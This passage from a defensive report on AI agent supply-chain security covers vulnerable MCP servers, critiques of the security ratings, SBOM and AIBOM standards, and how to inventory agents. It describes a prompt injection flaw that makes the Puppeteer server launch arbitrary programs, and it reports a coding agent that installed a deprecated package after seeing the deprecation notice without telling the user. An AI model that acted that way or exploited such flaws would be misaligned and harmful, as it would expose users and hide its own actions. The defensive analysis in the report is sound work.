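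The researchers also found four high-severity flaws in the archived servers. The worst is in the Puppeteer server, which lets an agent control a web browser. Through prompt injection, an attacker can make the server start any program on the machine instead of the browser. The maintainers closed the report as out of scope because they had archived the server in May 2025. Glow Labs knew of no attacks that used the flaw. No fix will come from that repository, so operators have to replace or contain the server.

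None of the four has a CVE number, so a search like the one He and colleagues ran would not find them.

Zorz reports that Glow Labs put npm downloads of the deprecated packages at over 17.3 million since July 2025, and that five of the packages are among npm's 100 most popular for MCP. The number of people exposed is certainly lower, because automated builds and repeat installations add to the total, but the downloads show that deprecation has not ended the packages' use. In one session, an agent looked up a deprecated package, received the deprecation notice, and installed it anyway without telling the user.

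Abandoned servers seem to be common. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) collected 8,401 projects from six directories and classed more than half as low-value or abandoned. Hasan and colleagues found healthy activity, with a median of 5.5 code changes a week compared with 2.5 for open-source projects in general. But they collected their data in June 2025, when the protocol was about six months old and few projects could have been abandoned yet.

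### The AI Risk Quadrant's 11%

The best-known figure for complete agents is 11%, from the AI Risk Quadrant, a rating of 100 commercial and publicly available products in ten classes, including coding agents, browser agents and office assistants. The rating's criteria don't support treating this figure as a pass rate, although Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* presents it as one.

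*AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026) classifies agents by two scores. The attack surface score, from 1 to 10, measures how many ways an attacker can get in. The defence score, from 0 to 15, is the total for five kinds of control, such as isolation and approval steps. The 11% of agents classed as "Fortified Leaders" score at least 7 for defence and at least 5 for attack surface.

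| Group | Attack surface | Defence | Share of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortified Leaders | 5 or more | 7 or more | 11% |
| Tight Operators | Under 5 | 7 or more | 33% |
| Exposed Giants | 5 or more | Under 7 | 40% |
| Humble Providers | Under 5 | Under 7 | 16% |

The 11% therefore excludes agents with strong defences and few openings for an attacker. Counting every agent that reached the defence threshold gives 44%, which is closer to what most readers would understand by passing a security bar.

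The rating's headline score can also be higher for an agent that is more exposed or could do more damage. Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* defines the score as B × (A·D/7 + 5) / (A + 5), where A is attack surface, D is defence and B is blast radius, the damage that a compromised agent could do. Higher scores are better. An agent with a blast radius of 5 and a defence of 10 scores 5.8 if its attack surface is 3, and 6.3 if its attack surface is 8. Doubling the blast radius doubles the score. The formula is meant to reward capability that comes with matching protection, so a buyer who wants the least dangerous agent should look at the three components separately.

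The assessors worked from public evidence and did not test each agent themselves. They scored the documented default configuration and gave no credit for controls that a customer has to switch on, so the rating is more useful for judging insecure defaults than for judging an agent that a careful operator has locked down. A control that only the vendor describes can earn at most two points out of three, and one without evidence earns none, so a low defence score can reflect poor documentation. Published vulnerabilities raise the attack-surface score, which makes heavily studied products look more exposed. The 100 agents are prominent products, and a random sample of the market might score differently.

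The press release for Adversa AI's *AIRQ* (2026) calls the rating independent, with contributors and reviewers from OWASP, NIST and other bodies. Adversa AI is a security company, and its launch page offers a product demonstration beside the results, so it has a commercial interest in alarming numbers. However, it has published the scoring rules, and buyers can check them. The launch page also says that 98% of the agents "ship critically vulnerable" because they combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Many useful agents need all three capabilities. The purchasing department's research agent would count as critically vulnerable even if fully patched and well configured.

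### Why the counts differ

| Source | What the researchers examined | How they looked for problems | What people checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | CVE records that mention MCP | Keyword search | The records | 24 flaws, with no rate |
| Hasan and colleagues | 1,899 open-source servers | Static analysis | Labels on 25 findings | 7.2% of servers |
| Kumar and colleagues | 222 popular Python servers | Static analysis | No count of confirmed findings | 86% of servers |
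| Ananto and colleagues | 273 servers that would run | Hostile test inputs | Every candidate bug | 43% of servers |
| Glow Labs | Coding sessions with a deprecated server | Reading transcripts | The source of the package name | No overall rate |
| Neelou and colleagues | 100 prominent agents | Scoring public evidence | Documented defaults | 44% reached the defence threshold |

Different scanners can give different results on the same servers. Ananto and colleagues ran ToFu and five other methods on their 273 servers. Cisco's scanner flagged 46, CodeQL flagged 95, ToFu flagged 118, and a code review by the language model Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 119. Although the last two counts are almost identical, only 71 servers appear in both sets. About three-quarters of the servers were flagged by at least one of the six methods.

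The tools disagree partly because they look for different things. CodeQL raised 59 alerts on a Google Workspace server where ToFu found nothing. Such alerts often concern general code hygiene, such as writing sensitive values to a log. ToFu's clean result is also weak evidence, because only one of the server's tools worked without a Google account. Using an agent to confirm flaws can also miss some. Another method, VIPER-MCP, flagged 48 servers and then used an agent to try to exploit them, which succeeded on 11. Four of the successes were on tools whose purpose is to run code. On one server where ToFu did find a flaw, the agent had tried only a harmless web address. According to Ananto and colleagues, *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026), a large-scale study of running servers, also found wide disagreement among scanners.

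Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* illustrates how an initial count of vulnerabilities can be several times higher than the count after further checks. An AI agent searched the code of about 19,000 servers and flagged 17,558 vulnerabilities. A second agent removed obvious errors, leaving just over 15,000. The researchers gave a random sample of 2,287 of these to a different model, which flagged only 438 (19%). They then reviewed those 438 by hand.

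In the ToFu study, confirmed bugs affected 43% of the 273 servers but 10% of their 3,405 tools, because one faulty tool is enough for a server to count as affected. The 10% is an underestimate, since ToFu could run fewer than half of the tools. The risk to a workflow differs from both figures because a workflow may use several servers. If an operator picked five of the 273 at random, the chance of getting at least one with a confirmed bug would be about 94%. Most of those bugs would be minor, and the operator might never enable the affected tool.

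Flaws in public code may not match those in deployed systems, because a GitHub repository may have no users and a company may run a modified copy behind a firewall. *Exposed by Design* (2026) examined live servers on the open internet and found that 91.8% of those it audited did not use OAuth, a standard way of granting limited access to an account. Some may use another kind of login, such as an API key. Within about 72 hours, 41.6% of the confirmed servers had disappeared, so many were probably short-lived experiments. This kind of search misses servers inside company networks, whose owners may configure them better or may rely on the firewall and keep the default settings.

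The three code scans also looked for weaknesses in the servers' own code, but the flaw in an unpatched component is often in a library it depends on. Hasan and colleagues cite earlier research in which 40% of JavaScript packages depended on code with known vulnerabilities, and many MCP servers use such packages. Counting outdated libraries would exaggerate the danger, though, because normal use may reach few of the flaws that a scanner reports, as in the ARIS test by Ji and colleagues.

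## What a bill of materials for a multi-agent workflow must record

Unlike these rates, a bill of materials can show the purchasing department whether its own research agent contains a vulnerable library, as long as the library is listed. The department then needs to know which files and accounts the research agent can reach, and which other agents rely on its output. Current standards handle packages well and models fairly well, but they have few fields for permissions, credentials and links between agents. Several researchers have proposed extensions to cover these.

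### An SBOM as a graph

The most useful part of an SBOM is its dependency graph. Each component is a point, with an arrow to every component it needs in order to work. In the purchasing department's SBOM, an arrow runs from the research agent to its web-page library. Suppose another runs from that library to a small package that decodes text.

When a flaw in the decoding package becomes public, a program can start at the package and follow the arrows backwards to the library and then to the research agent. The same search finds any other agent that contains the package. The path also shows that the library's maintainers and the vendor may have to act before the department can install a fix.

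These arrows show what software needs in order to run, but data often takes other routes. The report writer can start without the research agent, so an ordinary SBOM has no arrow between them. Yet a false summary from the research agent can still reach the report writer through the shared folder. A bill of materials for a workflow therefore needs arrows for data and permissions too. *AgentFlow* (2026), which presents a method for analysing agent programs, lists several such links, including which agents can call which tools, which resources those tools can reach, and how information passes through memory.

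### The 2026 minimum elements

On 29 July 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner bodies from around the world replaced the US government's 2021 baseline for software bills of materials (SBOMs). The new baseline, CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), has 17 data fields, ten of them new.

| Subject | Fields carried over from 2021 | New fields |
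|---|---|---|
| Each component | Name, version, producer, identifiers, dependency relationship | Hash value, hash algorithm, licence |
| The SBOM file itself | Author, timestamp | Author's signature, SBOM version, format name, format version, tool name, tool version, generation context |

A hash is a short value computed from a file and changes if anything in the file changes. A version number is only the producer's name for a release, so a vendor could replace research agent 2.4.1 with a different build under the same number. The hash would reveal the change. An SBOM author who has no access to the program file has to record the hash as unknown, which will often happen with agents that run on someone else's servers.

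The author's signature guards against tampering but doesn't show that the SBOM is complete. CISA treats accuracy and completeness as separate problems and suggests checking an SBOM against code repositories or an analysis of the finished program.

The tool fields record which program generated the SBOM. If that program later turns out to miss a certain kind of package, recipients can find every SBOM it generated.

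Generation context is the stage at which the author made the SBOM, either before, during or after the build that turns source code into a runnable program. A list made from source code shows the components the developers specified, while one made after the build shows those that ended up in the product. Neither includes plugins that an agent loads later. CISA also allows more specific labels, so an operator could mark a list as taken from the running system.

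CISA advises authors to treat copied code as a dependency on the project it came from. Otherwise, people tracing a flaw in the original would not find the copy.

### Coverage and unknown information

The 2021 rules required only top-level dependencies. An SBOM should now list every component, including transitive dependencies, and list two copies of a library separately if their details differ. This is meant to let recipients conclude that a flaw doesn't affect them if the vulnerable component isn't on the list.

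That conclusion is only safe if the author has marked the gaps. The author should state whether missing information is unknown or deliberately withheld, because the department can ask the vendor about a withheld component but may have to investigate one of unknown origin itself. CISA says recipients may treat an SBOM as incomplete if the author withholds essential component data. The author should issue a new SBOM with every release and correct the old one when errors are found.

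An SBOM may include security-relevant configuration files, but it doesn't have to. The research agent could therefore ship with a complete, signed SBOM that omits its open control page.

The minimum elements apply to AI software and online services as well as ordinary programs, but CISA added no fields specific to AI and refers readers to separate G7 guidance.

### The G7's seven clusters

In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, which describes what an AIBOM should contain. It adds 50 elements, grouped into seven clusters, to the ordinary SBOM.

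| Cluster | Elements | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who made the list, when and with which tool |
| System | 9 | The system's name, version, parts, data flows and intended use |
| Models | 13 | Each model's identity, hash, training, limitations and licence |
| Datasets | 10 | Each dataset's origin, content, sensitivity and licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware that the system runs on |
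| Security | 4 | Protective controls, certifications, the producer's security contact file and links to vulnerability databases |
| Performance indicators | 2 | Security test results, and operating figures such as uptime |

The text describes the elements as "not mandatory", and they create no requirements or standards, although some countries may require the same information by law. The document will probably change as AI develops, according to *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency.

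Agents fit mainly into the system cluster, which covers systems made of several AI elements "such as classifiers, large language models (LLMs) or AI agents". The purchasing department could list its four components there. The cluster's system data flow element covers how information moves between the parts, for example through multi-agent communication protocols and the interfaces of outside services. The department could use it to record the shared folder and the connection to the company database.

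However, an operator can fill in the data flow element with just a link to a document, which could be a diagram that a program can't search. In an incident, somebody would then have to trace the diagram by hand to find out which agents read the research agent's notes.

The only other explicit mention of agents as part of a system is in the security cluster, which lists defences against prompt injection as an example of a control. Tools appear among the examples of infrastructure software, next to libraries and frameworks. There is no element for a tool's permissions or the description of the tool given to the model. There is also no element for an agent's system prompt (its standing instructions), its memory, its credentials, its right to delegate work or the actions that need human approval. An operator could mention some of these under "access controls", but the text doesn't specify recording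 them for each agent.

The working group considered an element recording how much a system decides on its own. It acknowledged that this would help in judging the damage from a compromise, particularly with agents, but left it out and noted that countries might handle the matter differently.

Models and datasets account for 23 of the 50 elements. Those elements suit a company that trains or adapts models. The purchasing department uses somebody else's model, so it can't fill in most of them itself, and it would learn little from them about a flaw in a web-page library. The system, infrastructure and security clusters are more useful for that.

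### How CycloneDX and SPDX represent the parts

CISA names CycloneDX and SPDX as the two SBOM file formats in wide use. Neither CISA nor the G7 requires a particular one.

CycloneDX comes from OWASP, and Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025), adopted in December 2025, defines version 1.7. The format covers components, services, dependencies, vulnerabilities and machine learning models. An MCP server that the department installs is a component, an agent running on another company's machines is a service, and a model has its own component type. Ecma International also lists separate kinds of bill for online services, models and operations, which an operator can keep apart or combine.

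CycloneDX also allows extra attributes. An operator can already use them to record an agent's permissions, but another company's software won't be able to interpret these custom fields.

CycloneDX 2.0 would standardise some of them. CycloneDX announced the version for autumn 2026 and expected Ecma's approval in December. According to the announcement, a file can record an agent's declared behaviour (what it may do, which tools it may call and where it needs human approval) and its observed behaviour (what it actually did). The format will also describe trust boundaries and data flows in machine-readable form. Existing SBOMs will continue to work, so an operator has no reason to wait for version 2.0 before starting a list.

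Version 3 of SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, has separate profiles for different subjects. The AI profile records a model's architecture, training, test results and runtime requirements, and the Dataset profile records where data came from and how people may use it. Typed relationships connect these entries to ordinary software packages.

The first release candidate of SPDX 3.1 appeared in January 2026. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the number of relationship types grew from 59 to 76 and that the new profiles include one for services. This profile describes online services that cross company boundaries, so it is a natural place to record a remote agent. Security use cases for AI agents were still planned for the second release candidate.

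In OMG's *System Package Data Exchange (SPDX), v3.0*, an "Agent" is the party that something came from, so a search for agents in an SPDX file may return a list of suppliers rather than AI agents.

For most operators, the format matters less than the content. CISA advises organisations to accept any widely used format that works with others, and the department will probably have to take whichever its vendor produces.

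### Proposed extensions for agents

An agent BOM also covers agents, prompts, tools, permissions and the links between them. It has no agreed standard yet, and the main proposals focus on different parts of the problem.

*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) focuses on delegated authority, meaning what a deployed agent has permission to do. An SBOM may show that an agent contains a browser library, but not whether the agent can email a stranger without approval. The AgentRiskBOM format records each agent's tools, credentials, memory, level of autonomy, approval steps, logs and connections to other agents. It stores hashes of prompts rather than the prompts, and an operator can mark a field as unknown or not applicable.

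Dutta and Moharir pay particular attention to changes in an agent's permissions. Suppose the purchasing department gave the research agent a database token that could change records as well as read them. No package would change, so the SBOM would stay the same, but comparing the AgentRiskBOM files from before and after would show the added write permission. In a test on descriptions of 13 open-source agents, the comparison tool detected all 33 changes the researchers had introduced.

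That result is limited because every change was to a field that the format contains. It shows that the tool can compare two accurate files, but not that operators will keep them accurate. The researchers also scored several kinds of bill on 16 types of information and gave AgentRiskBOM 14 points, against 1 for an SBOM and 1.5 for an AIBOM. Thirteen of the 16 types were specific to agents, and AgentRiskBOM has fields for all 13, so its score mostly reflects what they designed it to record.

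*MCP Pitfall Lab* (Hao and Tan, 2026) proposes the Semantic MCP-BOM, which describes a tool server in more detail. It records each tool's description, the format of its inputs, and which inputs are dangerous, such as an email recipient or a web address. It also records whether a tool brings in sensitive material (a source) or can send material out or take a consequential action (a sink), and whether the server checks its inputs and keeps logs.

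The labels matter because a tool's input format may show that a field accepts text but not that the text decides where a confidential file goes. Hao and Tan tested a checker on servers with known mistakes, such as an unrestricted destination field. With only component names, or only input formats, it found none of the 12 mistakes. With the full set of fields, it found all 12 but also raised nine false alarms in the 12 cases without a mistake. The zero for input formats alone is partly due to the checker's rules, which report such a field only if it has a danger label.

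Some problems don't appear in a static list. A server may have a tool that reads email and another that posts messages, but only a record of a real run can show that text from the email ended up in a message. A lower risk score can also coincide with more successful attacks. After Hao and Tan added protections to a document server, the risk score calculated from its bill of materials fell from 15.75 to 5.40, but in a small test on an older model, the share of successful attacks rose from 8.3% to 25%.

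*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) outlines a shorter Agent Bill of Materials with four groups of fields: the model, the prompt and starting memory, the tools and MCP servers, and ordinary packages. The sample entry for a file server lists its name, version and hash, the folders it may read and write, a signature, and the date of its last audit. In Chu's comparison, CycloneDX has no equivalent for the permissions, the audit date, or the hash and origin of the system prompt.

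Chu also addresses models available only as an online service, where customers can't hash the model file. The provider would issue a certificate tying the model's name to a particular version of the service. Customers would have to trust the provider, but they would have a fixed statement to check against later. Chu supplies a schema and a program that checks files against it, but no tool that generates the bill of materials automatically.

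| Information | 2026 SBOM fields | G7 elements | AgentRiskBOM | Semantic MCP-BOM | Agent Bill of Materials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packages | Yes | Yes | By link | The server only | Yes |
| Model | As ordinary software | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| System prompt | No | No | Hash | No | Hash and origin |
| Tool descriptions and inputs | No | No | In part | Yes | Hash |
| Permissions | No | No | Yes | In part | Yes |
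| Credentials | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Human approval | No | No | Yes | In part | No |
| Links between agents | No | As an example | Yes | No | No |

AgentRiskBOM is the best starting point for a multi-agent workflow because it covers the links between agents. An operator with many MCP servers may want to add the input labels from the Semantic MCP-BOM, which has more detailed tool entries.

### One long list or a short profile

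An operator can put all this information in a single file or write a short profile of each agent that links to existing SBOMs. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue for a single structure in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*. Their Agent-BOM is a graph that connects a static inventory of models, prompts, tools and memory to records of each run, including the agent's goals, reasoning, decisions and actions. Without such a structure, they argue, investigators have to reconstruct an incident from inventories, logs and traces that don't fit together.

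Li and colleagues devised four attack scenarios and used the graph to trace a harmful action back to the text that caused it and forward to the agents it affected. They could not have done this with an ordinary inventory. But the graph grows with every run and may contain text from confidential documents. It is closer to an audit log than to a list a buyer could request from a vendor.

Even a purely static list has advantages as a single file, because an investigator can search it at once and no links in it can break. CISA accepts links to other SBOMs only if the recipient can open all of them. During an incident, the purchasing department might discover that the vendor's link requires a login nobody has.

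The drawback of a single file is that its information comes from different people and changes at different times. The vendor knows which packages the research agent contains, while the department decides which database token to give it. The package list changes with each release, but the department can widen a permission in seconds, and the provider of an online model can replace the model without a new release of the agent. Somebody would have to update and re-sign the whole file after each of these changes. The department may also want to show the package list to a customer without revealing which actions need no approval.

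Dutta and Moharir therefore recommend a profile that leaves packages to the SBOM and model details to the AIBOM. That is the better choice for a workflow built from several vendors' agents. The department should keep a copy of each linked SBOM and record its hash, so that it doesn't depend on the vendor's website. The department can still load all the files into one searchable graph if they use the same identifiers for the same components. A single file makes more sense when one team builds all the agents and releases them together.

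### A sample entry for the research agent

The purchasing department's profile of the research agent might look like this, with invented values.

| Field | Sample value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Name, version and producer | Research agent 2.4.1, from the outside vendor | Does a security notice concern this agent? |
| Program hash | SHA-256, starting 7c1e | Is the installed program the one the department reviewed? |
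| Linked SBOM | Vendor's CycloneDX file, made after the build; local copy and its hash | Does the agent contain the package in a new CVE record? |
| Model | Provider, name and version; hash unknown | Which model does the agent use, and has it changed? |
| System prompt | Hash; written by the vendor | Has anyone changed the agent's standing instructions? |
| Tools | Web reader, database search, note writer; dangerous inputs are the web address and file name | What could a hostile web page make the agent do? |
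| Permissions | Read public websites, search the database, read and write shared notes; the server's operating system blocks contracts and email | What could an intruder reach directly? |
| Credential | Database token; read-only; no other agent uses it; expires 31 March 2027 | What must the department cancel after a break-in? |
| Data links | Exchanges requests and results with the orchestrator; the other three components read its notes | Whose work needs checking if this agent fails? |
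| Human approval | None for searches or notes | Which actions can happen before a person sees them? |
| Settings | Control page accepts only local connections and asks for a password; hash of the settings file | Has someone corrected the insecure default? |
| Known gaps | Vendor withholds the details of one component | Where might a clean search be wrong? |
| Owner and last check | Named employee; 1 December 2026 | Who can answer questions, and how old is the entry? |

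If a flaw in the web-page library became public, the department would find the library in the linked SBOM. It would then follow the data links to the shared notes and the briefings based on them, and use the credential field to identify the token to replace. Because no other agent uses that token, cancelling it would stop only the research agent's database searches. From an SBOM alone, the department would have learned little more than that it had the library.

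The permissions field needs the most care. An operator who recorded that Anthropic's Git server was limited to one repository would have been wrong, because the server didn't enforce that limit. The sample entry therefore specifies that the operating system blocks access to contracts and email. If only the research agent's own settings blocked that access, a flaw in the agent could remove the restriction, and the department should assume that an intruder could reach the contracts.

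## Building the list and checking that it is complete

The purchasing department could write an entry for the research agent because it knew it had the agent. In a larger company, developers often install tool servers without telling anyone. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, cite a security vendor's finding that, across nearly 10,000 developer environments, about half of the developers had at least one MCP server, and some of those servers were missing from the company's inventory.

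An operator can look in source code, the configuration files of applications that run agents, container images (packaged copies of a program with the libraries and system files it needs), and the processes running on each machine. The operator then makes a list from each source, merges the lists, and compares the result with what is running.

| Place | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
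| Source code | Packages in lock files; agents and tools that the code defines | Anything added after the build; vendors' closed code |
| Configuration files | MCP servers and the commands that start them | Servers named in a database or on the command line; the packages inside each server |
| Container images | Packages installed in the image | Downloads after the container starts |
| Running processes | Agents and servers at work now | Anything idle at that moment; agents on another company's machines |

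### Source code

SBOM generators mostly read lock files, which record the exact version of every package a project installs, including transitive dependencies. In *Mind the Gap*, Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026) ran three widely used generators on 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects and compared the results with fresh lock files.

| Generator | JavaScript packages listed | Rust packages listed |
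|---|---|---|
| cdxgen | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| Syft | 43.8% | 100% |
| Trivy | 32.7% | 83.9% |

The JavaScript figures are low mainly because the tools leave out packages that developers need only for building and testing. Trivy omits them by default, and Syft omits them from some projects. In one project, Syft listed all 2,249 production packages and none of the 4,930 development packages. That is a reasonable list of what runs, but it would not help after an attack on a build tool.

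When the researchers removed the lock files, Syft and Trivy produced an empty SBOM. This result is more dangerous because a vulnerability scanner that reads an empty SBOM reports no problems. cdxgen installed the JavaScript packages itself to work out the list, but it found only 3.2% of the Rust packages. An operator should therefore create the lock file before generating the SBOM and treat an SBOM with no components as a failed scan.

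Folder names can also affect what a generator finds. The version of cdxgen in the study skipped lock files in any folder called "examples" and in some documentation and test folders. It would therefore miss an agent that began as an example and stayed in that folder when it went into use. The study didn't cover Python, which many agent frameworks are written in. It also didn't cover container images, where a generator can look for installed packages instead of lock files.

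### Configuration files

Claude Desktop, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor each keep a list of MCP servers in a file in the user's profile. Many applications also read a second file inside the project folder, which a search limited to user profiles will miss.

Less familiar applications have no standard place or name for their list of MCP servers. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, examined 1,723 open-source applications that connect to MCP servers. They found that 85.2% keep the list in a file, but only 30.7% of those call it `mcp.json`. Searching a disk for that name would therefore find the list for about 26% of the applications, and searching for any configuration file with "mcp" in its name would find it for about 59%. Another 14.8% keep the list only in a database, which may be the browser's own storage. A few applications have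 the server written into their code or take it from the command line, so it doesn't appear in a configuration file or a database.

It is safer to start from the applications in use and look up where each one lists its servers. This gives the operator each server's name and the command that starts it, but not the packages inside it.

### Servers started by a package runner

The start command is often `npx` followed by a package name. `npx` is a package runner that downloads the package from npm if the machine doesn't already have it, then starts it. `uvx` does the same for Python packages.

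The download doesn't change the project's own lock file, so an SBOM made from the source code omits the server and its dependencies. An SBOM of the container image omits them too if the first download happens after the container starts. This is probably the easiest way to miss an MCP server in an otherwise careful inventory, because the command is so common and the usual tools don't flag the omission. Coding agents add to the problem when they install deprecated servers unprompted, as in the MCPhantom pattern.

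The configuration file names the package but may not specify a version. Two machines with the same file can then run different code if one uses an old cached copy and the other downloads the latest release. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) found MCP configuration in 1,063 public agent setups, and 24.5% of those had at least one package with no fixed version. The sample favours repositories that advertise agent tools, so the share inside companies may differ.

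To list such a server properly, the operator can start it exactly as the agent would, find the folder where the runner stored the files, and generate an SBOM from that folder. The SBOM records the server's version and transitive dependencies on that machine on that day, so the operator has to check other machines separately.

### Running processes

A server started by a package runner appears in the process list while it is running. The list typically has the agent's application at the top, with its MCP servers and any command shells or browsers that they opened below it.

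Canale and Soulis built an open-source detector for Windows that combines the process list with network connections, configuration files, installed software and the system's record of past activity. A commercial coding agent left evidence of all these kinds, while a short homemade script left only two traces, a connection to an AI service and a command shell.

The detector's test ran on one workstation with 12 synthetic agents, three other AI components and nine ordinary workloads, each repeated five times. Some of the ordinary programs behaved exactly like agents but connected to a service unrelated to AI. Two simple rules based only on behaviour flagged all of these lookalikes. The detector flagged none of them because it also checks whether a program connects to a known AI service. It found every agent in most of the runs.

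The detector did less well with agents that worked intermittently, which appeared in about one scan in three. If scans were independent, eight hourly scans would catch such an agent 96% of the time. But they may not be independent. For example, scans made on the hour would always miss an agent that runs for a minute at ten past each hour. Logging each process as it starts would catch that agent but produce much more data. The detector also missed agents inside WSL 2, the Linux environment within Windows.

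None of these searches can list the packages inside a remote server. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) counted 18,770 active servers in the official MCP registry, of which 3,007 (16.0%) had a remote address but no public package or source code. The operator can record such a server's name, address and advertised tools, but has to ask the supplier for the rest.

### Merging the lists

Merging the lists is difficult because tools can identify the same component differently. In one project that Prado and colleagues studied, Syft listed a package as `@hot-loader/react-dom`, while cdxgen and Trivy used its local nickname, `react-dom`, which is also the name of a different and far more popular package. For another package, which came from GitHub, one tool gave the version as 0.1.3, another as a long commit code and the third as a download address. A simple merge would count that package three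 times, and a vulnerability search might match only one of the three entries.

Using one generator for everything avoids much of this. Where that isn't possible, the operator should convert names to those in the package registry and record where each entry came from. The origin is useful later because a server found only in a configuration file may be unused, while one found only among the running processes needs an explanation.

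When two methods of listing components disagree, the reason is worth investigating before anyone deletes the entry that doesn't match. *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (Radanliev, Maple and colleagues, 2026) describes a project where a direct scan of the folder found a vulnerable version of PyTorch, a machine learning library, but a scan of the project's SBOM found nothing. The two scans had covered different sets of installed packages.

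### How AgentFlow maps agents from code

A merged package list doesn't show which agent can use which tool. *AgentFlow* presents a program that works this out by analyzing source code without running it. The program builds a graph with six types of node: agents, prompts, models, capabilities (tools, MCP servers and skills), memory, and control policies such as approval steps.

1. It looks for the commands that agent frameworks use to define these parts. It recognises 143 of them across five frameworks, including LangChain/LangGraph, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK.
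2. It traces each name back to its definition. If an agent's tool list contains `send_email`, AgentFlow finds the line that defines `send_email` and learns that it is an MCP server that requires approval.
3. It connects each agent to its own prompt, model, tools and memory.
4. It adds the links between agents, which arise when one hands over a task or when one writes to a memory that another reads.

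The links in the graph record which parts belong together, where control can pass and where data can flow. In the paper's example, a research agent with a web search tool can hand its task to a second agent that sends email. The graph shows a route from the search results to the email tool that passes through an approval step.

AgentFlow's developers collected 5,399 Python projects from GitHub, 3,823 of them built with LangChain or LangGraph. They compared the tool with three others on a sample of 100.

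| Tool | Projects analysed | Entries | Links between agents and their parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFlow | 98 | 2,295 | 1,008 |
| Trusera | 100 | 3,615 | 0 |
| Drako | 100 | 971 | 0 |
| Cisco | 100 | 141 | 22 |

Trusera's list is the longest, but it consists mostly of models, packages and similar items and names no agents. Almost all of Cisco's links connect an agent to its model. The comparison is good evidence that the other tools leave out links. It is weaker evidence that AgentFlow's list is complete, because the comparison counts entries without reporting what share were correct, and AgentFlow's developers chose the categories.

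AgentFlow also uses the graph to look for prompt-to-tool risks. It reports one when text from a prompt can influence an agent, the agent can call a sensitive tool, and the text can be included in what the agent sends to that tool. It found 4,357 such routes in 238 projects, or 4.4% of all projects. (The paper's abstract gives 238 as the number of risks, but it is the number of projects.) The most common risk, found in 129 projects, was sending data to the outside.

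Two of the researchers checked 100 of the reports by hand and judged 73 to be real vulnerabilities. In 25 of the other 27, the route existed but led to something less harmful, such as a read-only database query. For an inventory, the better figure is therefore 98 correct routes out of 100. They also checked 100 agents that had powerful tools but no report, and found nine missed risks.

### What may happen and what does

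AgentFlow lists every route that the code permits. Reading the code cannot show which routes an agent will take, because that depends on the language model's output at run time. An agent with an email tool is therefore listed as able to send email even if it has never sent any. This is the right information for judging how much damage an intruder could do, but investigating an incident requires logs.

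The code also doesn't always show what a program will do when it runs. AgentFlow missed nine risks, in some cases because the program chose its tools while running or coordinated agents in a custom way that AgentFlow didn't recognise.

It doesn't cover finished products such as Claude Code and OpenClaw, or agents that people assemble in low-code services such as Dify. It reads only Python code that uses one of the five frameworks. The purchasing department could map the three components it wrote itself if it had used one of those frameworks. The department couldn't map the research agent, which it most needs to understand, because that agent came from a vendor as a finished program.

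### Recording what a program loads

Running the program and recording what it loads can fill part of this gap. Radanliev and colleagues tested a system that does this. Its "MCP" module is a Model-Container Profiler and its "A2A" module is Agent-for-Agent Telemetry, and neither is related to the Model Context Protocol or the Agent2Agent protocol. The modules follow fixed rules and contain no language model.

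The profiler lists what is installed before a job starts. The telemetry module monitors which libraries the job loads, and a third module checks whether known flaws matter in that setting. The system takes snapshots when the container starts, in the middle of the job and just before the job writes its output, then merges them. The later snapshots catch packages that the job downloads while running.

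The obvious measure of success is the capture rate:

capture rate = components that ran and are on the list ÷ all components that ran

The paper defines this measure but gives no value for it. The nearest figure comes from a test without the profiler, in which the share of missed components rose by 14%. The researchers determined which components had actually run by recording the libraries the program imported. The telemetry module relies on the same kind of record, so both could miss the same component.

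The paper does report how well a job could be repeated in an environment rebuilt from the list.

| System | Identical output | Equivalent output | Matching environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radanliev and colleagues | 96.4% | 98.6% | 100% |
| ReproZip | 72.1% | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| SciUnit | 68.5% | 91.2% | 71.4% |
| ProvStore | 22.6% | 57.8% | 18.3% |

"Equivalent" allows for tiny numerical differences. The three other systems help scientists package, test or document their work, and none of them produces an SBOM, so the table doesn't show that the new system would beat an ordinary generator. The jobs were also statistical, such as anonymising data and fitting models in R and Python, and involved no AI agents. The results suggest that repeated snapshots can describe a contained job well enough to rebuild it, while using about 4% of processor time. They provide little evidence about a workflow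 that calls remote agents, whose software the operator can't rebuild.

### Tests an auditor can run

The most direct test of a list is to plant something and see whether it appears. The auditor prepares a few harmless packages with distinctive names, each of which depends on a second harmless package, and has an engineer add them by different routes:

- one in a project's lock file;
- one as an MCP server in a project's configuration file, started with `npx` and no version;
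- one inside a running container;
- one as a process that runs for five minutes and stops.

An auditor can test whether the inventory is complete by adding a test package with a known dependency through each route by which third-party software enters the workflow. The people who maintain the inventory shouldn't know about the test. After the next regular update, the auditor checks the inventory for each package and its dependency. If a package is missing, the inventory doesn't cover the route used to add it. If the package appears without its dependency, the inventory process is recording package names without inspecting their contents.

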